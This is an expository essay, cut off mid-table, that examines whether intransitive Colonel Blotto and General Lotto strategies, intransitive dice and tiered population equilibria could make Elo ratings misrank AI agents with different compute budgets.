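# Do Colonel Blotto cycles show that Elo ratings misrank AI agents with different compute budgets?

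## Blotto games, Elo ratings and the claim to be tested

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a limited stock of soldiers among several battlefields without seeing the other's division, and the larger force takes each field. An Elo rating is a single number that sums up how well a competitor does against others. Chess federations publish Elo ratings for people, and AI researchers use them to rank programs that play games or answer the same prompts.

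A Blotto game can have a cycle of strategies in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Single-number ratings such as Elo cannot represent this cycle, because if A's rating is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's must be above C's. AI agents also use a limited resource, computation (compute), and some get far more of it than others. If compute worked the way soldiers do in Blotto, Elo might rank agents with unequal compute in the wrong order.

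### From soldiers to bids

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921. According to *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020), his paper was the first in game theory to describe pure strategies, which are fixed choices, and mixed strategies, in which a player picks among them at random. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the colonel's name to a memorandum that Gross and Wagner wrote for the US Air Force in 1950. The game took longest to solve for unequal armies, the case that matters for unequal compute. Gross and Wagner solved that case for two battlefields, but the economist Brian Roberson did not solve it for three or more battlefields of equal value until 2006.

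*Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) gives the rules for indivisible soldiers. A player scores 1 for each field where they have more soldiers than the opponent, −1 where they have fewer and 0 for a tie, and the payoff is the average over all fields. With nine soldiers and three fields, the division (4, 4, 1) beats (3, 3, 3) on the first two fields and loses the third, for a payoff of 1/3. The division (5, 2, 2) beats (4, 4, 1) on the first and last fields but loses to (3, 3, 3) on the last two, so the three divisions form a cycle. Every division of the nine soldiers loses to some other division, so a good player has to randomise.

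Randomising over several fields at once is hard to analyse, so game theorists have simplified the problem in two steps. In the Colonel Lotto game, the players still divide their soldiers into piles, but the piles are matched at random, so only their sizes matter. Fifteen soldiers in piles of 2, 4 and 9 amount to a random bid that is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, with an average of 15/3 = 5.

The General Lotto game drops the piles. Each player picks any probability distribution of non-negative bids with a prescribed average, called the player's Lotto budget. Each then draws one bid, and the higher bid wins. As Paarporn and Marden put it, the budget need hold only in expectation, so the game allows some distributions that real piles can't produce, such as one that sometimes bids more than the whole army. They add that the simplified game accurately approximates Blotto for ten or more fields.

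### A cycle among equals

Three players with the same Lotto budget can form a cycle. Let A draw from {2, 4, 9}, B from {1, 6, 8} and C from {3, 5, 7}, each number with probability 1/3, so that all three average 5. A and B have nine equally likely pairs of draws. A's 9 beats all three of B's numbers, and its 4 and 2 each beat only the 1, so A wins five of the nine pairs. Counted the same way, B beats C in five of nine pairs, and C beats A in five of nine.

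The results fit in a win matrix, the table of probabilities that the competitor in the row beats the one in the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| B | 4/9 | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| C | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

A 5/9 chance of winning a single draw is a small edge, but the edge is larger over a match. If the same players place their piles at random on three battlefields, and whoever takes two fields wins the match, each player wins its favourable pairing with probability 2/3.

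The cycle can occur even when no one plays badly. *The Emergence of League and Sub-League Structure in the Population Lotto Game* (Artiglio, Youkhana and Nishimura, 2022) studies a large population in which random pairs play General Lotto. It reproduces a 5/9 cycle of this kind by spreading each face of a die evenly over an interval of bids. A population split equally among the three dice is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. This is because the three dice together cover the range of bids evenly. Against an even spread, the chance of winning rises in a straight line with the bid, so it depends only on the average bid, which the budget fixes. Rearranging bids within the range therefore gains nothing, and bidding above it wastes soldiers.

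### What an Elo rating assumes

The Elo system turns a difference in ratings into a probability. If competitors *i* and *j* have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, it expects *i* to win with probability

$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

After a game it moves the rating in proportion to the surprise:

$$R_i^{\text{new}} = R_i + k\,(S - E_{ij}),$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $k$ is a step size. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount the other way. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025), which rates AI agents this way, uses a step of 32 and starts everyone at 1200. Suppose an agent still at 1200 meets one that has climbed to 1400. Its expected score is 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or 24.3 points, and the favourite drops to 1375.7. A win for the favourite would have shifted only 7.7 points.

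The Elo update rule is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model with the same win formula. Fitting this model directly means finding the ratings that make all the results, taken together, most probable. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, describe Elo updating as stochastic gradient descent on the same model, with the ratings moving slightly towards a better fit after each game. Because both methods use the same formula, an objection to the formula applies to both.

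Recent arenas for language-model agents fit a Bradley-Terry model and report the ratings on the Elo scale. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) centres its ratings on 1500, while *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which covers ten games, sets the lowest-rated model in each game to 0. The zero point is arbitrary because the expected-score formula uses only rating differences. In the second arena's chess ratings, Gemini 4 Carbon is 188 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gives it an expected score of about 75% against Flash.

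The formula demands more of a win matrix than the absence of cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, separate the two requirements. A win matrix is transitive if, whenever *i* beats *j* more than half the time and *j* beats *k* more than half the time, *i* also beats *k* more than half the time. It is additive if the sizes of the advantages add up as well. The measure of size is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and the condition is

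$$\text{logit}(P_{ij}) + \text{logit}(P_{jk}) = \text{logit}(P_{ik}).$$

Every additive matrix is transitive, but many transitive ones are not additive.

The dice fail both tests. A win probability of 5/9 means odds of 5 to 4, which corresponds to a gap of about 39 Elo points. If A is 39 points better than B, and B is 39 points better than C, then A should be 78 points better than C and win 61% of their games, but A wins 44%.

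### Three ways to be wrong

Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when the matrix is transitive. Bertrand and colleagues construct a family of three-player examples in which player 1 narrowly beats both others, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose the narrow win rate is 55% and the wide one is 95%. If all pairs meet equally often (a round robin), a Bradley-Terry fit rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1. That gap implies that player 2 wins 61% of the games between them, but player 1 actually wins 55%.

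Bertrand and colleagues count this as a failure to rank the players correctly, but whether it is one depends on what the ranking is for. Averaged over both opponents, player 2 wins 70% of games and player 1 only 55%, so Elo correctly ranks the two by how well they do against the field, though it picks the wrong favorite for a match between them.

"Misrank" can mean three things. First, an agent may have a lower rating than another despite a higher average probability of winning against the rest of the pool, with every opponent counted equally. Second, Elo may get single pairings wrong, as with players 1 and 2, even though it orders the averages correctly. Third, the order may change with the match schedule (how often each pair meets), although no agent has changed. Hamilton and colleagues prove that final ratings can depend on the schedule whenever the win matrix is not additive.

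Changing the pool has a similar effect, since an agent that leaves no longer plays the others. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of game-playing programs, reports that in preliminary experiments the ratings of fixed agents could vary significantly when the other agents in the pool changed. This observation was about ratings, which can change a lot without changing the order of the agents.

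### Which compute, and where the analogy has to hold

"Compute budget" can refer to training compute or match compute. Training compute is the computation a developer uses to produce an agent. Match compute is what the agent uses while it plays, for instance to search through possible moves or, in a language model, to write out more reasoning before it answers. The study of game-playing programs just mentioned compares learning algorithms under the same training budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) varies match compute. It rates a system separately at each budget of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so one system has a curve of ratings.

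Most lists do neither. In the chess list of *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, ten of the 39 models, rated between 1235 and 1648, range from 2,231 to 16,255 tokens per turn. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are both rated about 1315, although the Gemini model uses four times as many tokens. Tokens are a rough measure of compute, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Still, some pools clearly mix very different amounts of match compute, and the Blotto argument, if sound, should apply to them.

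The argument needs five things to be true together.

1. Compute acts like a Lotto budget: the total is fixed, and what an agent spends in one place it lacks in another. Artiglio and colleagues suggest money, time or innate skill as readings of the budget, so compute is a further step. A hard cap on tokens per match fits the picture fairly well. Training fits it less well, since practice on one kind of position can improve play in another, whereas a soldier never stands on two battlefields.

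2. Agents specialise. If all of them spread their compute in the same proportions, the richer agent would outbid the poorer one everywhere, and the win matrix would simply follow compute.

3. Agents commit before they know their opponent. In the game that Artiglio and colleagues study, players know what budgets are in the population but choose their bids before they learn whom they will meet. An agent whose training is over is in much the same position. An agent that decides during the match how long to think is not, because it can watch the opponent's moves and spend more where the threat is. This matters because in General Lotto, when both sides know whom they face and both play optimally, the richer side wins more often than not.

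4. Cycles cross budget lines. The three dice have equal budgets, so their cycle is no evidence about unequal ones. Crossing is possible, though. Replace A's {2, 4, 9} with {2, 4, 12}, which raises A's budget from 5 to 6. The 9 already beat everything, so not one result changes, and C still beats the richer A five times in nine. A has of course spent the extra badly. In the equilibria that Artiglio and colleagues describe, poorer players can beat richer ones only inside a tier, a group whose members beat everyone in lower groups with probability 1.

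5. Elo then orders the agents wrongly, in at least one of the three senses above. Placing an agent with less compute above one with more is not in itself an error, since the poorer agent may really win more games. And a cycle does not guarantee an error of every kind. Each of the three dice wins exactly half its games on average, with or without the 12, so there is no order of average strength for Elo to get wrong, though equal ratings would mispredict all three pairings.

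## Unequal budgets in two-player games and among random strategies

The three dice had equal budgets and formed a cycle. The effect of unequal budgets is simplest to see when two players know each other's budgets and both play as well as possible.

### The richer player's advantage

Suppose the richer player has a Lotto budget of $a$ and the poorer player has a budget of $b$. Artiglio and colleagues state the only Nash equilibrium of this game. The richer player bids uniformly at random between 0 and $2a$. The poorer player bids zero with probability $1 - b/a$ and otherwise bids as the richer player does. Bidding that way every time would exceed the poorer player's budget on average, so it gives up some contests to fight the others on equal terms.

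The richer player wins all the contests that the poorer one gives up, and half of the rest:

$$\left(1-\frac{b}{a}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{b}{a} = 1-\frac{b}{2a}.$$

Twice the budget gives a 75% chance of winning, and four times the budget gives 87.5%.

Neither player can do better by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. The poorer player gains nothing by rearranging its bids against the richer player's even spread, as with the three dice, so it can win at most $b/(2a)$ of the time. The richer player also gains nothing by rearranging its bids against the poorer player's mixture.

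With the uniform spread, the richer player therefore wins at least $1 - b/(2a)$ of the time against any opponent with budget $b$, whatever that opponent does, and it doesn't need to know whom it is facing. If all the players in a pool bid uniformly between zero and twice their own budgets, every pairing has the same win probability as in the two-player equilibrium. Agents that commit to a strategy in advance could therefore produce these win probabilities too.

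### Log budget as a rating

Paarporn and Marden point out that the equilibrium payoff depends on the budgets only through their ratio. What this implies for ratings is a fresh calculation, not part of their theorem. Write $d = \ln b_i - \ln b_j$ for the difference between the logarithms of two players' budgets. Player *i* then beats player *j* with probability

$$P_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d} & \text{if } d \ge 0,\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2}e^{d} & \text{if } d < 0. \end{cases}$$

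This is the distribution function of the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. One number per player, the log of the budget, is therefore enough to account for every pairing. Elo uses the logistic curve instead.

The two curves combine advantages differently. If one player has $r$ times the other's budget, the Lotto odds are $2r-1$ to 1, so a 2:1 budget gives odds of 3 to 1. Elo multiplies odds along a chain, so it predicts 9 to 1 (90%) after two steps of 2:1, whereas the true odds at 4:1 are 7 to 1 (87.5%). For any two steps $r, s > 1$, the chained odds exceed the true odds by $2(r-1)(s-1)$, so chaining always overstates the favourite's chances.

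| Budget ratio | Lotto win probability | Elo, chained from 2:1 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 75% | 75% |
| 4:1 | 87.5% | 90% |
| 8:1 | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| 16:1 | 96.9% | 98.8% |

The first doubling of the budget adds 191 Elo points, the second adds 147, and the gain from later doublings approaches 120, so no fixed number of Elo points per doubling fits the whole range.

A fit to all the results spreads this error out. Suppose players with budgets of 4, 2 and 1 meet in a round robin. The best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 73.7% for each 2:1 pairing, compared with a true value of 75%, and 88.8% for the 4:1 pairing, compared with 87.5%. Few evaluations include enough games to detect errors of that size. The fit must still rank the players correctly in a round robin, because a player with a larger budget does better than one with a smaller budget against every opponent they share.

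With other match schedules the order can be wrong. For example, players with budgets of 4, 3.6, 2 and 1 might meet in only three pairings: 4 against 1, 3.6 against 2, and 2 against 1. A Bradley-Terry fit rates the richest player 338 points above the poorest. It rates the player with 3.6 about 357 points above the poorest, because it adds the gap between 3.6 and 2 to the gap between 2 and 1. The second-richest player therefore gets the top rating, although the richest would win 55% of the games between them. The ratings misrank these players by budget without any cycle, because the fit applies the wrong curve to a sparse schedule.

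### Real battlefields and majorities

In Colonel Blotto, a player can't exceed its budget in one match and make up for it in another. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, compare Blotto with General Lotto, using Roberson's 2006 solution for Blotto with equally valuable battlefields. With $n$ battlefields, the expected share of battlefields won matches the Lotto formula as long as the poorer player has at least $2/n$ of the richer player's budget. As the gap widens, the poorer player concentrates on smaller random sets of battlefields, until at $2/n$ it can't shrink the set further. Below $2/n$, the poorer player wins less than the Lotto formula predicts. Below $1/n$, the richer player can outbid the poorer one on every battlefield at once.

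The range of budget ratios over which the formula holds thus depends on the number of battlefields. With ten fields, it holds up to 5:1, and beyond 10:1 the richer player can win every field. With three fields, those limits are 1.5:1 and 3:1. Elo also can't represent a win probability of 100%, since that would require an infinite rating gap.

All these figures are shares of battlefields, whereas a rating system usually records who won the match. If the majority of fields decides the match, the same advantage produces a larger gap in results. For example, if the richer player wins each field with probability 75%, independently of the others, it wins 84% of matches over three fields and 95% over nine. The players would also change their strategies, since a player who needs two fields out of three has no use for the third. Paarporn and Marden report that theorists have derived equilibrium strategies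 for the majority rule only for three fields.

Some objectives weaken the advantage instead. Paarporn and Marden give the solution for a General Lotto game in which a defender must hold all $n$ targets and an attacker needs only one. With five targets, a defender with twice the attacker's budget succeeds only 20% of the time, while an attacker with twice the defender's budget succeeds 95% of the time. If the two players swap roles after each game, the one with double the budget wins 57.5% of games, far less than 75%.

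In any of these games, a richer player still ranks no lower than a poorer one if the rules treat both sides alike. It can leave its surplus unused and play exactly as the poorer one would, so with optimal play it can't do worse than break even. If soldiers are divisible, doubling both armies only changes the unit of measurement, so the budget ratio still determines the result. Optimal play between two informed opponents may therefore need a different curve for each set of rules, but it can't produce a cycle. This argument assumes that both sides value the battlefields alike. Kovenock and Roberson prove that when the two sides' values differ, the same budgets can support several equilibria with different payoffs.

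### Random strategies with equal budgets

Cycles occur only if at least one player departs from this kind of play. An extreme departure is to choose a strategy at random from all those the budget allows, which mathematicians have studied using dice. A die with $n$ faces is a Lotto strategy that bids the number on each face with equal probability, and its Lotto budget is the average of those numbers. One die beats another if it is more likely to roll the higher number than the lower.

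Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013), in *Intransitive Dice*, considered $n$-sided dice with whole-number faces from 1 to $n$ that add up to $n(n+1)/2$, the same total as a standard $n$-sided die. For $n = 4$ there are five such dice, and three of them form a cycle: (1, 1, 4, 4) beats (1, 3, 3, 3), which beats (2, 2, 2, 4), which beats (1, 1, 4, 4). Dice with few faces often tie. Of the ten sets of three that these five dice allow, eight contain a tie, one is a cycle and one is transitive. With seven faces, about 15% of sets are cycles. From simulations with more faces, they conjectured that ties disappear as $n$ grows and that the share of cycles approaches 1/4.

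If coin flips decided which die beat which, three dice would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because they can beat one another in eight patterns and two of those are cycles, one in each direction. A quarter is also the highest share of cycles that any model of this kind can reach in the limit.

In *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (2022), Polymath, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, proved the conjecture for a slightly different way of picking dice. It gives equal weight to every ordered sequence of faces with the right total, so (1, 3, 3, 3) counts four times, once for each position of the 1. Sah and Sawhney then proved the conjecture for the original model, which counts each die once, in *The intransitive dice kernel* (2023). If faces needn't be whole numbers, the probability of a cycle is already close to the limit for three-sided dice with a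 fixed total. *Exact probabilities for three and four dice in the balanced uniform model* (2023) gives it as 307/1280, or just under 24%.

Polymath's proof shows that almost every die beats about half of the others and loses to about half. So there is hardly any order of strength for Elo to get wrong, even though cycles are as common as they can be. One die's advantage over another is also tiny. Sah and Sawhney show that the winning margin, counted in pairs of faces, grows in proportion to $n$, while the number of pairs is $n^2$. With a thousand faces on each die, the odds of winning a roll would typically differ from even by well under a tenth of a percentage point. No realistic number of games would be enough to detect such a cycle under any rating system.

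However, the results of matchups between dice are not quite like coin flips. Cornacchia and Hazła (2020), in *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom*, proved for a continuous version of the model that four dice can be ranked without a cycle more often than the 3/8 (0.375) expected from coin flips. In experiments, the figure was about 0.39.

### Only one distribution of bids keeps the cycles

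The one-in-four chance of a cycle also depends on how the faces are distributed. In the models above, they are spread evenly over a range, apart from the condition on the total. In *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018), Hazła, Mossel and colleagues drew each face from some other continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and again kept only dice with equal totals. They proved that the probability of a cycle among three dice then tends to zero. The theorem requires a continuous density on an interval and twelve finite moments, which rules out distributions with very heavy tails, but they suspect that it holds more widely.

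The proof finds a hidden rating. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a random face from the distribution falls below $x$. With probability tending to 1, die $A$ beats die $B$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(a_i) > \sum_{i=1}^{n} F(b_i).$$

Each sum divided by $n$ is the chance that the die beats a single face drawn from the common distribution. This chance measures how well the die does against the field, and Elo ranks competitors by this measure in a round robin. For large dice of this kind, the die that does best against the field also wins head to head.

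The even spread is the exception because its $F$ is a straight line, so a die's score depends only on its total. This distribution matters because optimal Lotto play produces it. In the two-player equilibrium, bids are uniform so that rearranging them gains nothing, and the random dice can form so many cycles for the same reason.

### How close the budgets have to be

If the totals can vary, the cycles disappear even when the spread is uniform. Hazła and colleagues report a result from the Polymath project that, for faces between 1 and $n$, the die with the higher total wins with high probability once the two totals differ by significantly more than $n \log n$. For a thousand faces, $n \log n$ is about 6,900, or 1.4% of the average total of about 500,000. The result gives only the threshold's order of magnitude, so the true threshold may be several times larger, but it shrinks as a share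 of the budget as the number of faces grows. Sah and Sawhney call intransitivity in these models "extremely delicate".

Hazła and colleagues prove that dice with independent faces from almost any continuous distribution, and no condition on the total, are transitive with probability tending to 1, and the hidden rating again determines who wins. They extend this to certain dice with correlated faces, so the result doesn't require independent bids. *A Central Limit Theorem for intransitive dice* (Coelho, Franco and colleagues, 2023) extends it to dice with different numbers of faces, provided that the numbers grow in proportion.

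Elections also form more cycles when the contests are close. If many voters rank three candidates at random, majority votes between pairs of candidates form a cycle about 8.8% of the time. Hazła and colleagues prove that this rises to 25% when all three votes are nearly tied. The vote margins can be much larger than the gaps in total at which dice still cycle often.

Compute budgets in AI often differ by a factor of two or ten. If agents were like random dice drawn from one distribution, differences that large would leave almost no cycles.

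### Specialists can cycle with unequal budgets

Agents need not all draw from the same distribution, and here the mathematics points the other way. The statistician Bradley Efron constructed four dice in the 1960s that Coelho and colleagues list:

| Die | Faces | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 20 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 18 |

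Die A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. In two of these pairings, the die with the smaller budget wins. A beats B with 11% less budget, and B beats C with 10% less. A 2/3 chance of winning is equivalent to about 120 Elo points, so these advantages are strong, unlike the slight ones between random dice.

Such a cycle can also persist when the dice are generated randomly. Coelho and colleagues start from any set of dice that forms a cycle and build larger random dice by drawing each new die's faces from one of the originals. As the number of faces grows, the probability that the new dice form the same cycle tends to 1 exponentially fast. If the originals are Efron's dice, the resulting players have different average budgets and plenty of random variation, but they still cycle almost every time because each has a different style.

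*Generalized Intransitive Dice* (2019) proves that suitably chosen dice can reproduce any pattern of wins among any number of players. Unequal budgets don't by themselves prevent this, because only the order of the faces matters, as when the 9 became a 12. Cycles among random strategies from a common source therefore require near-equal budgets, but cycles among specialists don't.

Specialists that form such cycles give up the guarantee that a uniform spread would provide. Die C has an average of 3.33 and B an average of 3. C would beat B 55% of the time by bidding uniformly between 0 and 6.67, but with its actual faces it wins only a third of the time. A player who faced only B would have no reason to choose those faces over the uniform bid. But C's faces beat D two times in three, and a player facing a whole population must weigh one kind of opponent against another.

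## Populations of Lotto players: tiers by budget, cycles within tiers

In the Population Lotto Game of Artiglio and colleagues, each player commits to a distribution of bids before meeting a random opponent from the population, so it cannot tailor its bids to any one opponent.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008) had already studied essentially the same game in *Choosing Fair Lotteries to Defeat the Competition*. Two gamblers each have a budget that the other can't see. Each may buy any fair lottery, meaning one whose average payout equals its price, and the larger payout wins. An opponent with a hidden budget is equivalent to a random member of a population, so their results provide an independent check.

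### The test for an equilibrium

Let $G(x)$ be the share of all bids in the population that lie below $x$. A player who bids $x$ wins with probability $G(x)$. The slope of $G$ is the density of bids at $x$, and it measures how much a slightly higher bid raises that probability.

Artiglio and colleagues prove that the population is in a Nash equilibrium if the density never rises as bids get higher and is constant between each player's lowest and highest bids.

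If the density of bids rose somewhere, a player bidding there could replace its bid with two equally likely ones, one slightly higher and one slightly lower. Its average bid would stay the same, but the higher bid would gain more wins than the lower bid lost. If the density instead dropped partway through a player's range, the player could raise some low bids and lower some high bids by the same amount. The low bids would then beat many more rival bids, while the high bids would lose to only a few more. Wagman and Conitzer use the same outward and inward shifts to prove that the chance of winning must follow a straight line over the bids that a player uses.

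Efron's four dice fail this test. Six of their 24 faces are 3s and only two are 0s, so the faces cluster towards the middle. The player with die B, which always bids 3, wins half its contests on average across the four dice. It would win nearly 62.5% if it bid slightly above 3 almost every time and zero otherwise to stay within budget. Specialists can therefore form a cycle that disappears once they start to improve their play.

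The second part of the test creates the tiers, which Artiglio and colleagues call leagues. Wherever the density drops, each player's bids must all be below the drop or all above it, and players above it always beat players below it. A cycle can't include players from two tiers, because someone in the lower tier would have to beat someone in the upper one.

### Average success rises with budget

In equilibrium, a player with budget $b$ has an average win rate of $G(b)$. Artiglio and colleagues derive this from the second part of the test. Over the player's range, the chance of winning rises linearly with the bid, so the average chance of winning equals the chance at the average bid. The player would win just as often against this population if it bid its whole budget every time.

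Since $G$ rises with $x$, a richer player wins more often on average against the whole population than a poorer one does, if players meet opponents in proportion to their numbers. This holds in every equilibrium, with or without cycles, but it does not determine who wins any particular pairing.

### How far apart budgets must be

The test also shows when two groups of players fall into separate tiers. The threshold below is a new calculation from the test, not one of the published theorems.

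Let the poorer group have size $m_1$ and budget $b_1$, and let the richer group have size $m_2$ and budget $b_2$. If they are in separate tiers, the poorer group's bids fill the range from 0 to $2b_1$ evenly, since that is the even spread with an average of $b_1$. The richer group's bids start at $2b_1$. To average $b_2$ they must end at $2b_2 - 2b_1$, so they cover a width of $2b_2 - 4b_1$. The density must not rise from the lower range to the upper one:

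$$\frac{m_2}{2b_2-4b_1} \le \frac{m_1}{2b_1}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \frac{b_2}{b_1} \ge 2 + \frac{m_2}{m_1}.$$

The threshold includes a 2 because poorer players bid up to twice their budget, and richer players have to bid above that. It includes the ratio of group sizes because a larger group of rich players has to spread its bids over a wider range, or they would be packed more densely than the poorer players' bids. Two groups of equal size separate at a budget ratio of 3. If rich players are very rare, a ratio just above 2 is enough.

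Below the threshold, the two groups share one range, which runs from zero to twice the average budget of the whole population.

Wagman and Conitzer's results agree with this. In one example, an opponent is equally likely to have a budget of $b/2$ or $3b/2$. The poorer type bids evenly between 0 and $b$ and the richer type between $b$ and $2b$, so at a budget ratio of 3 the two ranges meet only at $b$. They also prove a necessary condition for players with different budgets to fill a single range evenly between them. For two groups of any sizes, it reduces to a budget ratio of at most $2 + m_2/m_1$.

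The algorithm of Artiglio and colleagues provides another check. It finds an equilibrium for any finite list of group sizes and budgets, and the equilibrium it finds has a special property. If every player above some budget left, the strategies of those who stayed would still be an equilibrium, wherever the line was drawn. Only one equilibrium has this property, and "budget-ordered" is a convenient name for it. With two groups, the property forces the poorer players to bid as they would alone, evenly between 0 and $2b_1$. The richer players must then add just enough bids in that range to keep the total density level, which is

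$$\frac{(m_1+m_2)^2}{2(m_1b_1+m_2b_2)} - \frac{m_1}{2b_1}.$$

This falls to zero when $b_2/b_1$ reaches $2 + m_2/m_1$. At or above that ratio, the richer players don't bid in the poorer players' range.

A hierarchy can also exist inside a tier, which Artiglio and colleagues call sub-league structure. In a simple case, two groups are the same size and one has exactly three times the budget of the other. The density of bids is the same across both groups' ranges, so no drop marks the boundary between them, but the richer group always wins. In a more extreme case from Wagman and Conitzer, budgets are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and each player always bids exactly its own budget. The pool of bids is flat, as it was for the three dice with equal budgets, but the richer player wins every match.

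### Why the richer group does better than in a duel

For two equal groups, the win rate between them follows from the average win rates. Half of a player's opponents come from its own group, and against those the group as a whole must win half the time. The rest of its average comes from the other group. If the richer group has $r$ times the poorer group's budget, with $r$ between 1 and 3, it wins a share

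$$\frac{3r-1}{2(r+1)}$$

of the matches between the groups. The table compares this with the two-player game in which both sides know whom they face.

| Budget ratio | Richer side wins, two equal groups | Richer side wins, informed duel |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5:1 | 70% | 66.7% |
| 2:1 | 83.3% | 75% |
| 3:1 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 4:1 | 100% | 87.5% |

Half of a poorer player's opponents in the population are no richer than it is, and bids high enough to threaten richer players are wasted against that half. When richer players have at least three times its budget, a poorer player does best to ignore them and choose its bids to beat players with its own budget.

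Agents that commit in advance therefore need not produce the smooth curve of the informed duel. Even a moderate gap in budgets can decide every match.

With more than two tiers, the same factor applies to budgets measured from the lowest bid in the lower tier, so the ratio between raw budgets can be much smaller. For example, four groups of equal size with budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 7 bid on the ranges 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 8. The richest group has only 40% more than the next one and still beats it every time.

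Budgets that double from one group to the next separate almost completely as well. Take five equal groups with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

| Budgets | Range of bids | Density (group sizes per unit of bid) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 to 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 to 5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 5 to 11 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 11 to 21 | 0.10 |

The density falls at every step, so the arrangement passes the test. Only the two poorest groups share a tier, and the players with a budget of 2 win five-sixths of their matches against the other group. No cycle can run from group to group. If compute acted like a Lotto budget, a pool with equal numbers of agents at each doubling of compute would form an almost perfect ranking by compute.

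### A cycle between three budgets

Cycles between groups with different budgets need at least three groups in one tier. An example with three groups of equal size shows how they arise. Let the number $k$ stand for a bid spread evenly over the interval from $k-1$ to $k$, so that 3 means a random bid between 2 and 3. Each group picks one of its three numbers with equal probability:

- Low uses {3, 5, 6} and has a budget of 4.17.
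- Middle uses {2, 4, 9} and has a budget of 4.5.
- High uses {1, 7, 8} and has a budget of 4.83.

Low beats Middle in five of the nine equally likely pairs of numbers, because its 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and 6 each beat both the 2 and the 4. Middle also beats High in five of nine, because its 9 beats everything and its 2 and 4 each beat the 1. High beats Low in six of nine, because its 7 and 8 beat all of Low's numbers. The cycle therefore spans groups with different budgets, and in two of its three pairings the group with the smaller budget is more likely to win.

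Each number from 1 to 9 belongs to exactly one group, so the pooled bids are spread evenly from 0 to 9. As with the three equal-budget dice, this makes the arrangement an equilibrium. The average win rates are the budgets divided by 9, or 46.3% for Low, 50% for Middle and 53.7% for High. Averaging the individual pairings, including those within a group, gives the same figures.

We now add a fourth group, Top, which is as large as each of the others and has a budget of 18. The first three groups have an average budget of 4.5, and Top is a third of their combined size, so it separates from them at a budget of $(2 + 1/3) \times 4.5 = 10.5$. Top's budget is well above that. It spreads its bids evenly between 9 and 27 and wins every match against the other three.

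| | Low | Middle | High | Top | Average without Top | Average with Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 0 | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Middle | 4/9 | 1/2 | 5/9 | 0 | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| High | 6/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 | 0 | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| Top | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | – | 87.5% |

The lower groups could bid in Top's range, but they would win fewer matches by doing so. A High player that spent its whole budget on bids of 18 could make one 27% of the time. Such a bid wins seven matches in eight, so the player would win 23.5% of its matches overall, compared with 40.3% if it stayed in its own range.

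The budgets in this cycle are within 16% of each other, but cycles in equilibrium can also occur with budgets further apart. Suppose that four equal groups share the numbers from 1 to 20. The first takes {1, 2, 3, 19, 20}, with a budget of 8.5, the second takes {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}, with a budget of 5.5, and the other two divide the remaining numbers in any way. The second group wins 60% of its matches against the first, although the first group's budget is 55% larger.

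The richer group loses because it puts slightly more than half its bids at the very bottom and the rest at the very top, while the poorer group bids just above the bottom pile. With finer divisions of this kind, a group can lose to one with little more than half its budget. In a tier of ten equal groups, a group can lose to one with little more than a fifth of its budget. Such upsets require a tier of at least three groups. No tier in the doubling population has more than two, so no group there loses to a poorer one.

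### The same budgets without a cycle

The same three budgets allow equilibria in which the richer group wins more than half the time in every pairing, so Low, Middle and High don't have to form a cycle.

In the budget-ordered equilibrium, Low bids evenly between 0 and 8.33, as it would if it were alone. Middle and High bid almost evenly over the same range, but Middle puts some extra weight between 8.33 and 8.67, and High puts some between 8.67 and 9.

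Wagman and Conitzer construct another, which works whenever every budget lies between $k/2$ and $3k/2$, where $k$ is the average budget. Each player first takes a fair gamble that leaves it with either $k/2$ or $3k/2$. If it ends with $k/2$, it draws its bid uniformly between 0 and $k$, and otherwise it draws uniformly between $k$ and $2k$. Richer players reach $3k/2$ more often, so a player with budget $b$ beats one with budget $b'$ with probability $1/2 + (b-b')/(2k)$, and the richer player is always more likely to win.

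| | Cycle | Budget-ordered | Two-stage gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low beats Middle | 55.6% | 46.2% | 46.3% |
| Middle beats High | 55.6% | 46.2% | 46.3% |
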